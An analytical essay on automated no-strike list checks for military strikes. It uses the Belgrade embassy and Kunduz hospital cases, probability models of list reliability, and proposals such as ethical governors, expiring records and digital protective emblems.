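Such evidence is becoming harder to collect. DeCamp reports that Africa Command had announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by 29 November, and that it gave no casualty estimate for the latest one.

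## What an automated check would have caught in each strike

We cannot isolate the effect of one program from casualty totals like those from Somalia, but enough is public about Belgrade and Kunduz to work out what a particular check would have done. The simplest automated check compares every aim point with a stored no-strike list and, if one matches, warns the crew or blocks the weapon. The test below assumes that the official accounts are right and that the check works as designed.

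In Belgrade, the program would have cleared the embassy as a target, just as the staff did after searching the databases. The embassy's entry gave a location about four miles from the aim point, so a search within 200 metres of that point would have found no match.

Only a different list could have changed the result. If the NATO flight controller was right that the alliance's own no-strike map had the embassy's new address, the same program would have flagged the target in Naples but not in Washington. A warning would probably have been enough to stop the strike, since by the official account nobody wanted to hit an embassy.

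The Kunduz hospital's entry was correct, so the result there depends on which position the program reads and where it keeps its list.

| Position the program reads | Where it keeps the list | Result in Kunduz |
|---|---|---|
| Requested coordinates, 200-metre search | Anywhere it can reach | Passes, because the hospital is about 400 metres away |
| Requested coordinates, 500-metre search | On the aircraft | Reports a hospital nearby, but not that the crew is aiming at it |
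| Aim point | At headquarters, over the satellite link | Cannot run; passes if it treats a missing list as an empty one |
| Aim point, sent by radio | At Bagram | Warns if the numbers arrive legibly, about a minute before the firing |
| Aim point | On the aircraft | Warns that a hospital is at the aim point |

Only the last design would have given the crew a clear warning in good time, and only if it had kept a copy of the list from an earlier flight. After the early launch, a program that relied on someone loading the list before each flight would have had nothing to search. An old copy would have been enough, because the hospital had been on the list for eleven months.

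With such a copy, the warning could have appeared when the crew first picked out the hospital, more than an hour before they fired. The fire control officer and the camera operator already doubted the target. A message naming the MSF hospital would have given them a specific objection to raise with the JTAC, who had answered their vaguer ones by insisting that the Taliban held the compound. He might have insisted again, and commanders did bypass their alerts before the Minab strike. If the program had blocked the weapon instead of only warning the crew, they could not have fired until someone with authority released it.

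### The chance of catching a protected site

Two strikes show how a check can fail but not how often it would. For that, the five conditions from the start can serve as a simple probability model: the site is on the list, its position is current, the program reads the real aim point, the comparison takes place, and the alarm reaches someone who can stop the strike. The check works only if all five hold, so

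chance of a catch = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅

Each *p* is the probability that its condition holds, given that a protected site is in danger and all the earlier conditions have held. If each *p* were 0.95, an illustrative figure, the product would be 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, and the check would miss nearly one endangered site in four. For the check to catch 95 per cent of endangered sites, each *p* would have to be about 0.99.

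The probabilities have to be conditional because the failures can overlap. Suppose that 10 of 100 clinics are missing from a list and that 10 of the 100 have moved in the past year. If the missing clinics are the same ones that moved, the list is right for 90 clinics, but multiplying 0.9 by 0.9 gives only 81.

Overlap can also make matters worse. Hurried launches like the one before Kunduz would make a figure for *p*₄ averaged over all flights too optimistic.

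Software mainly improves the comparison, though a good design can also help with reading the aim point and delivering the alarm. If it makes all three steps certain, the chance of a catch rises to 0.95², or about 0.90. The remaining misses come from sites that are missing from the list or listed at the wrong location, which a better search cannot fix. In Belgrade, *p*₂ was effectively zero, so the product was too, regardless of the other four probabilities.

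### Three reviews of one list

In Belgrade the extra reviews added nothing because they shared a source. The model shows how far this also applies to an automated check. If three reviewers each have the 0.77 chance of catching an endangered site, and they use separate lists and make independent errors, the chance that all three miss it is 0.226³, or about 1.2 per cent.

If they share one list, they can still catch one another's slips in the last three conditions, but they all inherit its errors. The chance that at least one succeeds is then

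0.95² × [1 − (1 − 0.95³)³] ≈ 0.90

| Number of reviews | One shared list | Separate, independent lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 77% |
| 2 | 88% | 95% |
| 3 | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | Almost 100% |

When people do the comparison, extra reviews of a shared list help somewhat, because a second reader may notice what a tired one missed. Repeating the comparison with reliable software adds nothing, because the second and third runs on the same list catch the same 90 per cent as the first. Three independent lists would raise the figure to 99.9 per cent.

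Tenet told Congress that the review of the target was circular, which left the process open to "a single point of data base failure". An automated check would have the same weakness if three headquarters ran it on copies of one database, though a log of three separate approvals would make it look safer.

### How quickly a list goes out of date

The value of *p*₂ depends on how often sites change and how often somebody checks the entries. Let *k* be the yearly rate at which sites move or open, and suppose that staff go through the whole list every *T* years and correct every error. The chance that a given site has not changed *t* years after a refresh is *e*^(−*kt*), so the share of sites with a wrong or missing entry by then is 1 − *e*^(−*kt*). Averaging this over the whole interval from 0 to *T* gives

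average stale share = 1 − (1 − *e*^(−*kT*)) / (*kT*)

For *k* = 0.05 and *T* = 3, *kT* is 0.15 and the average share is about 7 per cent. The share rises from zero just after a refresh to almost 14 per cent just before the next. A newly opened site is strictly missing rather than stale, but the search fails in the same way.

The next table applies the formula to two invented rates of change.

| Sites that move or open | Monthly refresh | Yearly | Every 3 years | Every 10 years |
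|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 0.2% | 2.5% | 7% | 21% |
| 20% a year | 0.8% | 9% | 25% | 57% |

When *kT* is small, the average is about half of *kT*, so refreshing twice as often roughly halves the error. In the five-part model, a 7 per cent stale share lowers the chance of a catch from 0.77 to 0.76, and a 25 per cent share lowers it to 0.61.

The formula probably underestimates how much of a list is wrong in wartime. It assumes that sites change at a steady rate, but clinics close or move when fighting reaches them, which is also when aircrews begin to use the list. If the rate jumped to one change per site per year at the start of a war, 22 per cent of a list that was perfect at the outset would be wrong after three months. The formula also assumes that a refresh finds every error. Repeated approvals at Minab missed one, so *T* should be the number of years since somebody last confirmed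 what the building was.

### How complete the location data are

The Pentagon does not publish its no-strike lists, so outsiders cannot measure how many hospitals or schools are missing from them. In Kunduz, only one of MSF's four sites was on the list when the gunship fired. That is poor coverage, but four sites in one city are far too few to generalise from.

Public maps give a better idea of how hard the task is, though armed forces also have other sources. The most widely used is OpenStreetMap, a free world map that volunteers edit. *Mapping physical access to healthcare for older adults in sub-Saharan Africa* found 24,571 health facilities on it across the region. An inventory compiled mainly from health ministries' lists had 98,745 public facilities, about four times as many. The map may contain fewer than a quarter of the facilities in the inventory, because some of those it shows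 may not be in the inventory. Both figures cover the whole region, not just its war zones.

A building can also be on the map without a useful label. *A Topic Modeling Approach to Classifying Open Street Map Health Clinics* (2022) examined ten African countries. In Benin, one of the ten, about 92 per cent of the map's entries had a tag that didn't show their function. Only 0.19 per cent were tagged as schools and 0.004 per cent as clinics. Most of the entries with uninformative tags are presumably ordinary buildings, but a program that identifies protected sites by function would miss any schools among them.

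South Sudan's data come closer to wartime conditions. The UN humanitarian office's database there listed 1,877 health facilities, according to *Spatial accessibility to basic public health services in South Sudan*. Surveyors had recorded the locations of 78.5 per cent of them with GPS receivers. The coordinates for the other 400 or so came from the name of the village or place. These are accurate enough for estimating how far people walk to a clinic, but if a clinic stands 600 metres from its village's recorded point, a 200-metre search around the clinic will miss its database entry. The researchers also had to remove duplicates and facilities that had stopped working because of conflict, destruction or lack of money.

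Official sources also disagree with each other. *A reproducible picture of open access health facility data in Africa* compared Zambia's national list with a World Health Organization dataset and found that they differed on the locations and types of facilities. Some differences between countries come from how hospitals are defined. India has 55,634 hospitals on OpenStreetMap, but *Global maps of travel time to emergency and tertiary hospitals* (2026) points out that these include many small private nursing homes, which mappers elsewhere might not call hospitals.

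The most careful count of medical facilities in a city under attack covers Mariupol, Ukraine. *The effect of conflict on damage to medical facilities in Mariupol, Ukraine* (Poole, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) combined four databases that it describes as independent of each other. Together they held 169 points and outlines marked as medical. Removing duplicates, non-medical places and any facility listed in only one database left 73. The paper does not break down the 96 removed entries by reason, so they do not show how many facilities a single database would have missed.

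Requiring two sources made sense for documenting damage to buildings that were certainly medical. The rule would be dangerous for a no-strike list, because a clinic that only one source mentions may still be full of patients.

Even a complete list protects a hospital only from an attacker who is trying to spare it. The Mariupol study found that Russia's siege damaged 56 of the 73 facilities, although at least two databases had published the location of each. The researchers could not tell from the pattern of damage whether Russian forces had aimed at medical buildings or destroyed nearly everything around them.

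None of these studies measured how many schools or hospitals in a war zone are recorded correctly on a military list. Their figures suggest that 0.95 would be too high for the first two conditions in many poor countries, particularly for small clinics, but the true value is unknown.

### How often forces mistake civilians for a target

A no-strike check can help when attackers have chosen the wrong place, as in both strikes, or when they have the right target but do not know that a protected site is beside it. How much a check could achieve depends partly on how common these mistakes are.

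Larry Lewis of CNA, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, studies civilian casualties using a method that grew out of research on friendly fire. Analysts reconstructed each incident from investigation files, data from combat systems and press reports, and looked for causes that recurred. CNA began applying the method to civilian casualties in Afghanistan in 2009, during the war. According to *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), it later extended the work to Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen, covering about 2,000 incidents in all.

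Commanders in Afghanistan had assumed that civilians usually died because they were close to a valid target. They took precautions based on that assumption between 2006 and 2008, but the number of incidents kept rising. CNA found that in about half the incidents, troops had attacked a civilian target they mistook for an enemy. More accurate weapons do not help in such cases, because they are aimed at the wrong target.

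CNA (2018) gives "about half" as a share of civilian casualties, whereas Lewis and Ilachinski give it as a share of incidents. The two shares would be equal only if both kinds of incident caused similar numbers of casualties on average, so the figure is rough. Others cite it widely. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) uses it to argue that avoiding misidentification also saves weapons and effort, but appears to draw on CNA's work rather than a second measurement.

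*"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) reports a much lower share for Iraq and Syria. It uses more than 1,300 American military assessments of reported civilian casualties from airstrikes between September 2014 and January 2018, which Khan, a journalist, obtained through a lawsuit. The military judged a little over 200 of the reports credible, and The New York Times found that misidentification was involved in only 4 per cent of those. At the sites its reporters visited, the figure was 17 per cent, and misidentification accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries.

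The gap between 4 and 17 per cent probably reflects how the military investigated. Its reviewers relied heavily on video from the aircraft and visited the scene of only one strike in the set. More than half of the cases they accepted involved somebody who walked into view after the crew released the weapon. Video shows that clearly, but it is much less likely to show that a supposed headquarters was a family's home, especially to a reviewer who starts from the intelligence that led to the strike.

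The difference from Afghanistan may have other causes. CNA's figure includes ground troops, who had to judge strangers at close range, while the assessments from Iraq and Syria cover only air attacks, many of them in cities. The reporters' sites were also not a random sample. The share of harm from misidentification could therefore be anywhere from a few per cent to about half, depending on the war and who is counting.

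### How much harm a list could prevent

Most cases of mistaken identity do not involve a place that could have been on a no-strike list. CNA reports that in Afghanistan, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter, and a helicopter crew attacked a convoy carrying women and children.

Lewis and Ilachinski distinguish misperception, in which forces misread how people look or behave, from misassociation, in which they attach correct information about an enemy to the wrong people or place. The Kunduz and Belgrade strikes were both misassociations. Checking a target against the no-strike list can catch a misassociation if the place wrongly targeted is a fixed site with its own entry.

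An automated check could not catch even some mistakes about buildings. In September 2015 an American airstrike in Mosul hit two homes and killed four civilians. Analysts had concluded that Islamic State controlled the site, partly because they saw men opening and closing a gate for cars. Private houses are protected, but a program that flagged every house would flag almost every target in a city.

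A list can also be missing sites that were removed by mistake. Hathaway and Khan found that the military often took hospitals and other sites off its restricted lists after wrongly concluding that civilians had stopped using them. It removed a hospital in Mosul that it believed Islamic State had turned into a headquarters. A week before the strike, surveillance showed children at the building, and planners decided that attacking at night would address the risk to them. The strike killed at least four civilians. In Tabqa in Syria, the case for removing another supposed headquarters from the no-strike list rested on a single report nearly six months old. An automated check would have passed both buildings because someone had already decided to remove their protection, which was the decision the check was supposed to question.

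A no-strike list adds less than one might expect for collateral damage, where the target is correct and the victims are nearby, because planners who know of a hospital beside the target already include it in their estimate. Lewis and Ilachinski found that most collateral harm was unanticipated, often because nobody had seen the people inside a building or because they arrived after the estimate. At the sites in Iraq and Syria that reporters visited, a failure to detect civilians contributed to the harm in 37 per cent of cases. Secondary explosions, such as those from stored weapons, caused half of the deaths and injuries there, and some cases involved both.

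None of these studies counts the incidents in which the victims were at a fixed site that belonged on a no-strike list, so any figure for how many incidents a check could address is a guess. The table shows the results for each measured share of misidentification, assuming that one misidentification in ten involves such a site and using the 0.77 chance of a catch.

| Share of incidents involving misidentification | Incidents a list could address | Incidents the check would catch |
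|---|---|---|
| About 50% (Afghanistan, CNA) | 5% | 3.9% |
| 17% (Iraq and Syria, sites visited) | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| 4% (Iraq and Syria, military records) | 0.4% | 0.3% |

If three in ten were of this kind, every figure in the last two columns would triple, and the check would still miss the large majority of incidents. Counting nearby sites that planners overlooked would also raise the figures, but there are no numbers for them either.

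Strikes on sites such as hospitals and schools could account for a much larger share of deaths than of incidents, because these buildings hold many people. If such strikes made up 5 per cent of incidents and killed ten times as many people on average as other strikes, they would account for about a third of deaths.

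## Making a machine check less dependent on its list

Since the 2000s, engineers have been designing checks that are built into the weapon. Two well-known designs are the "ethical governor" by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and the "minimally-just AI" by two Australian researchers, Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz. Either could stop a strike ordered by a person or another program, but both depend heavily on other people's data about where protected places are.

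### The ethical governor

Arkin's governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. It handles each proposed attack in four steps.

1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into statements, such as "the target is near a medical facility".
2. It compares these with stored prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks the attack if any of them applies.
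3. It blocks the attack if nothing in the mission's orders requires it.
4. It searches the available weapons and release positions for the combination that does least harm, and blocks the attack if none is acceptable.

Arkin's team tested a prototype governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, although the bomb might have killed the people in the taxi.

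These tests showed that the rules gave the intended answers when the facts supplied were right. The researchers had put the cemetery and the hospital on the map themselves, and they said they were assuming that targets could one day be identified accurately. The rules also treat missing information unevenly. The governor permits an attack only if the target is identified with enough certainty, but it applies the hospital prohibition only if a statement places a hospital nearby. If the hospital's record is missing or wrong, that statement is absent and the prohibition does not block the attack.

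### Minimally-just AI

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, thought the governor too ambitious, because a machine that works out everything the law permits has to interpret a great deal, and its mistakes could kill people. In their alternative, the machine can only forbid attacks. People choose the target in the usual way, and the weapon aborts if it unexpectedly encounters a protected symbol, a sign of surrender or a protected location stored in its memory.

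This was a conceptual model with no prototype. The nearest thing to an implementation is Athena AI, an Australian system that Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*. Some of them had helped to develop it. Its image classifier looks for protected symbols, non-combatants, injuries and signs of surrender, and warns an operator. The paper gives no detection rates, and independent testing was still under way.

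A classifier reduces dependence on the list because it can detect things nobody recorded. But it would have done little in Belgrade, because the embassy had no red cross and satellite-guided bombs have no camera. In such cases, either the data behind the check has to improve or the software has to detect when the data is too weak to use.

### Records that expire

An expiry date on each entry is a remedy for stale records. The software stores the date when someone last confirmed who was using a building, and it treats the entry as unconfirmed after a fixed period.

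An expired target record, like the one for the school in Minab, should no longer support a strike, but an expired no-strike entry should continue to protect its site. A hospital doesn't become a target just because nobody has updated its entry.

In Belgrade, however, marking the embassy's entry as expired would not have changed a search around the aim point, because the entry was four miles away. The software would also need a rule that an embassy without a confirmed address could be anywhere in the city, so no search there should come back "clear" until somebody finds it. With a one-year limit, the entry would have expired by 1997, and staff would then have had to ask where the Chinese embassy was.

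The main cost is labour. If a list has 20,000 entries, each entry expires after six months and each confirmation takes 20 minutes, staff would need about 13,300 hours a year, or roughly eight full-time people. That is cheap by military standards, but the agencies neglected this kind of routine work before 1999. The citywide rule would also be unworkable for schools, because in a large city at least one school's entry will nearly always be out of date. The rule suits embassies, which are few and easy to telephone.

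### An answer of "unknown"

For schools and clinics, a better approach is to let the software return "unknown" as well as "match" and "clear". It would return "unknown" when the list is missing, as in Kunduz, or when the search runs properly but the data is too poor to justify a clearance.

A command can calculate how poor is too poor. Let *s* be the share of buildings of a given type that are protected, and *c* the share of protected sites that the list records correctly. If a search finds nothing at a building of that type, then

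chance that it is protected anyway = *s*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *sc*)

Suppose one in 50 buildings that look like offices in a district is a clinic, school or embassy. If the list records 90 per cent of these correctly, a building that a search of the list doesn't find still has about a one in 490 chance of being protected. If the list records only half, the chance is one in 99. A command that accepted a risk of up to one in 200 would label the first result "clear" and the second "unknown".

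This calculation needs a measured value of *c*, which requires regular audits. If the software returns "unknown" for most buildings in a poor country, staff will soon learn to click past it. Each "unknown" therefore has to lead to a specific task that somebody has time to do, such as looking at a recent image or calling an aid agency.

### How somebody knew the location

Hamre suggested that target folders could describe how analysts had located a target, and that the standard should be higher for office buildings in cities than for large, distinctive sites such as refineries. Software could apply both ideas if each record had separate fields for the precision of the position and for how analysts had identified the institution there. The FDSP's record might then have had high precision for position and "inferred from house numbers on other streets" for identity. A simple rule could return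 "unknown" for any urban office block whose identity was inferred.

A recorded method would help more than a confidence score, because reviewers can question a method. The officer who drew the lines in Belgrade may well have been confident, and a score of 90 per cent would have passed his confidence on to every reviewer. People also need training to use scores, and Roberson and colleagues include interpreting confidence ratings in what Athena's operators must learn.

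The software should also label each fact with its origin and keep that label when somebody copies the fact. It can then count origins instead of databases, so that four databases with an address from the same report count as one source. When two origins disagree, the software should return "unknown".

Sources with separate origins also fill each other's gaps. If one covers 80 per cent of a city's clinics and another covers 70 per cent, and their omissions are unrelated, together they cover 1 − (0.2 × 0.3), or 94 per cent. But somebody has to collect the data twice and settle the disagreements. The origin labels are also easy to lose, since an analyst who retypes an address from one system into another may well enter himself as the source.

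### Checking the aim point

None of these remedies would have helped the crew over Kunduz, who were aiming at the wrong building. Catching that error requires software that is connected to the aircraft's fire control, reads the aim point just before each attack, and compares it with the no-strike list and the coordinates the ground force requested.

The comparison with the requested coordinates needs a tolerance, because no two measurements agree exactly. If errors follow the usual bell curve in both directions, and *R* is the distance that contains 90 per cent of them, the chance that an error exceeds *k* times *R* is 0.1 to the power *k*². At twice *R*, this is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. With the gunship's invented error of 45 metres from earlier, an alarm set at 90 metres would hardly ever sound without cause, and the real gap of about 400 metres would have triggered it. Instruments sometimes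 produce much larger errors than the bell curve predicts, but a crew would want an alarm in those cases too.

Engineers would have to connect the software to each type of aircraft, which is expensive. Crews would also need new coordinates from the ground each time they switched from one legitimate target to another, which is awkward when the target is a moving vehicle. The comparison would not catch the error when the requested coordinates are themselves wrong, as in Belgrade.

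### Refusing to fire without data

The strictest remedy for a missing list is to lock the weapon until the list is loaded. But the gunship took off early because soldiers were calling for help, and a lock could have stopped the crew from firing to protect them. On the invented figures used earlier for hurried launches, the guns would have been locked on one in 38 of the flights on which a crew needed to fire.

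Most of those cases are avoidable. If the aircraft keeps its last copy of the list, it misses only the latest changes when the link fails, and the lock applies only when there is no copy. For flights without a copy, a commander could unlock the weapon and record the reason. Arkin's team planned a similar safeguard for the governor, requiring permission from two people to change a stored law of war. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) also built an advisor that deals with the operator's responsibility, and examined the effects of letting operators override the machine.

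People will routinely use an override that is easy, as the bypassed alerts before the Minab strike suggest, but a difficult one may keep soldiers waiting under fire. A reasonable compromise is to make the override quick when troops are in immediate danger and slow otherwise, and to review every use afterwards. People will stretch the meaning of "immediate danger", but the commander in Kunduz would at least have had to say what the danger was.

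### Detecting change from above

Software can compare satellite pictures of a place taken on different dates and flag new walls, gates or buildings. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an explainer built around a fictional strike, describes how such systems learn what a place normally looks like and report anything unusual. These systems may not reliably distinguish a threat from ordinary variation.

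False alarms are manageable when the software is used to update records. Suppose it scans 10,000 recorded buildings each month, 5 per cent of them change visibly in a year, and it detects 80 per cent of the changes but flags 2 per cent of unchanged buildings. It would raise about 33 correct alarms and 200 false ones a month. At 20 minutes each, an analyst could review them all in 78 hours. The software should mark a flagged record "unknown" at once, so that the finding cannot be lost before it reaches the database, as happened before the Minab strike.

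Pictures show construction better than they show occupants. If a clinic moves into an existing shop, the roof may look the same. The same technique can also endanger the places it might protect. In Airwars' story, the algorithms flag twelve sites of unusual activity, and the military makes them potential targets. One is a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The trucks could equally belong to an aid group that has moved in, so a detected change should be a reason to find out what a building is used for, never evidence that it is hostile.

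### Emblems for machines

Emblem recognition is the most independent of these remedies because it gets its information from the site itself. But it fails on buildings without a visible emblem, as both strikes show. According to *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), most international medical charities use their own logos even where they could use the red cross. A program trained only on the symbols in the Geneva Conventions would therefore miss hospitals marked with just a charity's logo.

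The best reply is to have the software stop an attack when it recognizes a protective emblem, but never treat the absence of one as evidence that the target can be attacked. If the software then misses an emblem, it does no harm, as long as people don't check less carefully because they have the software.

Someone could also paint over a symbol so that people still recognize it but software misreads it. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which markings resembling wear made a program read stop signs as speed limit signs every time. Another team found that programs which first locate the sign in the whole scene were not fooled. Galliott and Scholz want the code and test images to be public so that others can look for such weaknesses, though this would also help attackers.

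Painted signs are less useful against fast weapons because they can be recognised only at short range. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2024), in *A next-generation protective emblem*, put that range at about 100 metres, which a cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second covers in 0.4 seconds. They propose a radio emblem for hospitals.

1. The hospital constantly transmits a radar signal containing its position and a secure code.
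2. An approaching missile receives the signal and works out its own position by satellite.
3. It asks a database whether a protected site is registered there and whether the code is genuine.
4. It sends a radio query to an electronic tag in the building.
5. When the tag replies, the missile abandons its attack.

They estimate that this could give up to 30 seconds' warning. Nobody has built it, and it would require transmitters at every clinic and the refitting or scrapping of older weapons. The third step, a database check, also depends on the list. A clinic that moved last month would transmit correctly from its new building but fail the check if the list still had its old address. Hinck and colleagues suggest referring unclear cases to a person.

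### The Red Cross's digital emblem

A digital signature could let a weapon verify a code without contacting a database. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is developing a digital emblem that uses such signatures, but it is meant to protect against hacking. D'Cunha and Vignati (2026) explain in *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* that cyber operations are now common in war and that protected status has to be visible in cyberspace too. The emblem would mark a hospital's servers, so it would not have protected the building in Kunduz.

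The ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* dates the work to 2020. On 9 July 2026 the ICRC showed a prototype in Geneva, developed with ETH Zurich, a technical university. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* reports that testing will take several more years, that the cost is unknown and that governments will have to amend the law. They could change an annex to a 1977 protocol, as they might for any new technical signal, or negotiate a new protocol, which would take longer. *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*, a technical report from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, is due in January 2028.

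Several requirements in the July 2026 draft by Fainchtein and colleagues would nevertheless suit a no-strike list:

- An emblem can have a validity window, and the credentials behind it can be short-lived, so a stolen key soon becomes useless.
- The overall design must not assume that an internet connection is available.
- An attacker can check for an emblem without the owner noticing. Otherwise the check would reveal that an attack was coming, and no attacker would make it.
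- The owner can remove the emblem without leaving a trace, because displaying one may attract attacks.

For now, the emblem has to identify what it marks, such as a server, by an internet domain name. The draft mentions that later versions might identify an object by where a chip is attached, which could extend the idea to buildings.

Signatures also partly answer the objection that fighters will use emblems for cover. Anyone can paint a red cross on an arms store, but only an authorised body could sign a digital one, and it could revoke the signature. Galliott and Scholz add that misusing the emblem is already illegal and that the Red Cross could help to identify suspicious sites. However, a signature proves only who issued the emblem, not what is inside the building. False accusations of misuse are also a danger. According to the BBC's *Syria War*, the Syrian government said that facilities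 hit in its war had been taken over by terrorist groups. A check should therefore hold the strike while somebody examines the evidence of misuse, and should not release it on the attacker's word alone.

### The dispute over the UN's list in Syria

Syria is the main example supporting the objection that attackers can use a shared list to find targets. Under a UN arrangement, hospitals could give their coordinates to be passed on to Russia, Turkey and the United States. Medical groups said in a statement on ReliefWeb that they shared coordinates only after the staff of each facility had agreed.

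In June 2019 the UN's aid chief, Mark Lowcock, told the Security Council that 26 health facilities had been hit in north-west Syria since late April, some of which had shared their positions. He said the system for sharing positions might have been used to target them, according to TRT World's *UN investigates how Syrian regime acquired coordinates of Idlib hospitals* (2019). He also said some aid groups felt that sharing coordinates "paints a target on their backs", according to The Moscow Times' *UN chief urges Russia and Turkey to stabilize Syria's Idlib without delay*. RFE/RL reports that Lowcock wrote to Russia to ask how it used the information. Russia denied targeting hospitals.

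A UN board of inquiry examined seven attacks and reached conclusions on six. Security Council Report's *May 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020) says the board attributed four to the Syrian government "and/or its allies", one to the government and one to an armed opposition group. This is good evidence that being on the list did not save these places, but weak evidence that the list led anyone to them, because identifying the attackers doesn't reveal how they found the building.

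Other evidence is mixed. The Syrian Network for Human Rights could not say with certainty that sharing coordinates had helped the bombers, though it considered this likely and saw no benefit in taking part (report summary, SNHR 2019). It also found that medical organisations had shared the coordinates of only 20 to 50 per cent of their facilities, choosing ones that aircraft or informers could easily find anyway. So even if listed hospitals were hit more often, their visibility might explain it. SyriaUntold's *To share or not to share?* (2020) describes two hospitals that kept their coordinates private and were still put out of service. A fairer test would compare how often each hospital was attacked in the months before and after it joined, but the fighting was also intensifying, so the result would be hard to interpret.

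The uncertainty was enough to damage the system, and Russia left it in June 2020 (*Russia Quits UN System Aimed at Protecting Hospitals, Aid in Syria*, The Algemeiner, 2020). Jan Egeland, a former UN adviser on Syria, argued that such lists can work if a loud and reliable investigation follows each attack, so that attackers expect consequences (*The UN Failed to Save Hospitals in Syria*, Asharq Al-Awsat). He seems right, because no list or emblem can restrain an attacker who wants to hit hospitals and expects to go unpunished.

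The practical worry with an automated check is that the list will leak. An army that puts the list on thousands of drones will lose some of them, and the enemy may recover the list. Scrambling the positions with a one-way code would not hide them for long. A city 10 kilometres across has only 10,000 squares 100 metres wide, so a computer could scramble the position of every square and see which results match the list. A leak would do little harm to large hospitals, because their locations are already well known. To protect hidden clinics, the army could load only the entries for the area a drone is going to, or a clinic could decide that it is safer off the list.

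### What to measure first

A command would need to know how often an automated check works before relying on it. Research has concentrated on testing machines' rules, but testing their data is just as necessary. A Naval Postgraduate School project runs unmanned vessels through simulated missions to certify their ethical constraints, and Arkin, Wagner and colleagues describe a method for rating a weapon's legal and ethical readiness in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

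Planted records would test every step after a site is on the list. Testers would add imaginary hospitals to an exercise copy, order mock strikes on them and count how many of those orders reach a person who stops the attack. If 300 trials produce no miss, the true miss rate is probably below 1 per cent, using the rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of trials. Testers could also move a real clinic's entry in the exercise copy and see how long the staff take to notice. They should never move an entry in the live list as a test.

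An audit would estimate how many of the list's entries are wrong and how many sites are missing from it. Auditors draw entries at random, find out what is at each place today and record when each entry was last confirmed. If 10 entries out of 200 are wrong, the error rate for the whole list is probably between 2 and 9 per cent. Checking entries cannot reveal missing sites, so auditors also need a second list that was compiled independently. Suppose the military lists 60 clinics in a city, an aid agency lists 50, and 40 appear on both. The military has found 40 of the agency's 50, or 80 per cent. If it has also found 80 per cent of all the clinics in the city, there are about 75. The two lists together cover 70, so about five are on neither. This estimate is too low if both lists tend to miss the same small clinics, which is likely.

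Replays of past strikes would test the whole system. Testers would feed it the recorded aim points and messages from Belgrade, Kunduz and Minab, with each list exactly as it stood that day, since any program would look good with a corrected list. Engineers who know these cases can easily design software that passes them, so an independent team should also test it on cases the engineers haven't seen. The replays should include several hundred strikes that hit the right target, to measure how often the check would have wrongly stopped one.

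These tests have to include the people who use the software. *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military* (Galliott and Scholz, 2020) lists complacency among the possible consequences of the design it proposes. Suppose a crew working alone catches 80 per cent of wrong targets, and the software catches 77 per cent of those the crew misses. Together they miss 4.6 per cent. If the crew becomes complacent and catches only half, they miss 11.5 per cent, and if the crew catches fewer than about 13 per cent, they miss more than the crew did alone. Testers can measure this by giving crews the same mock targets with and without the software, and by recording how often crews override a correct alarm.
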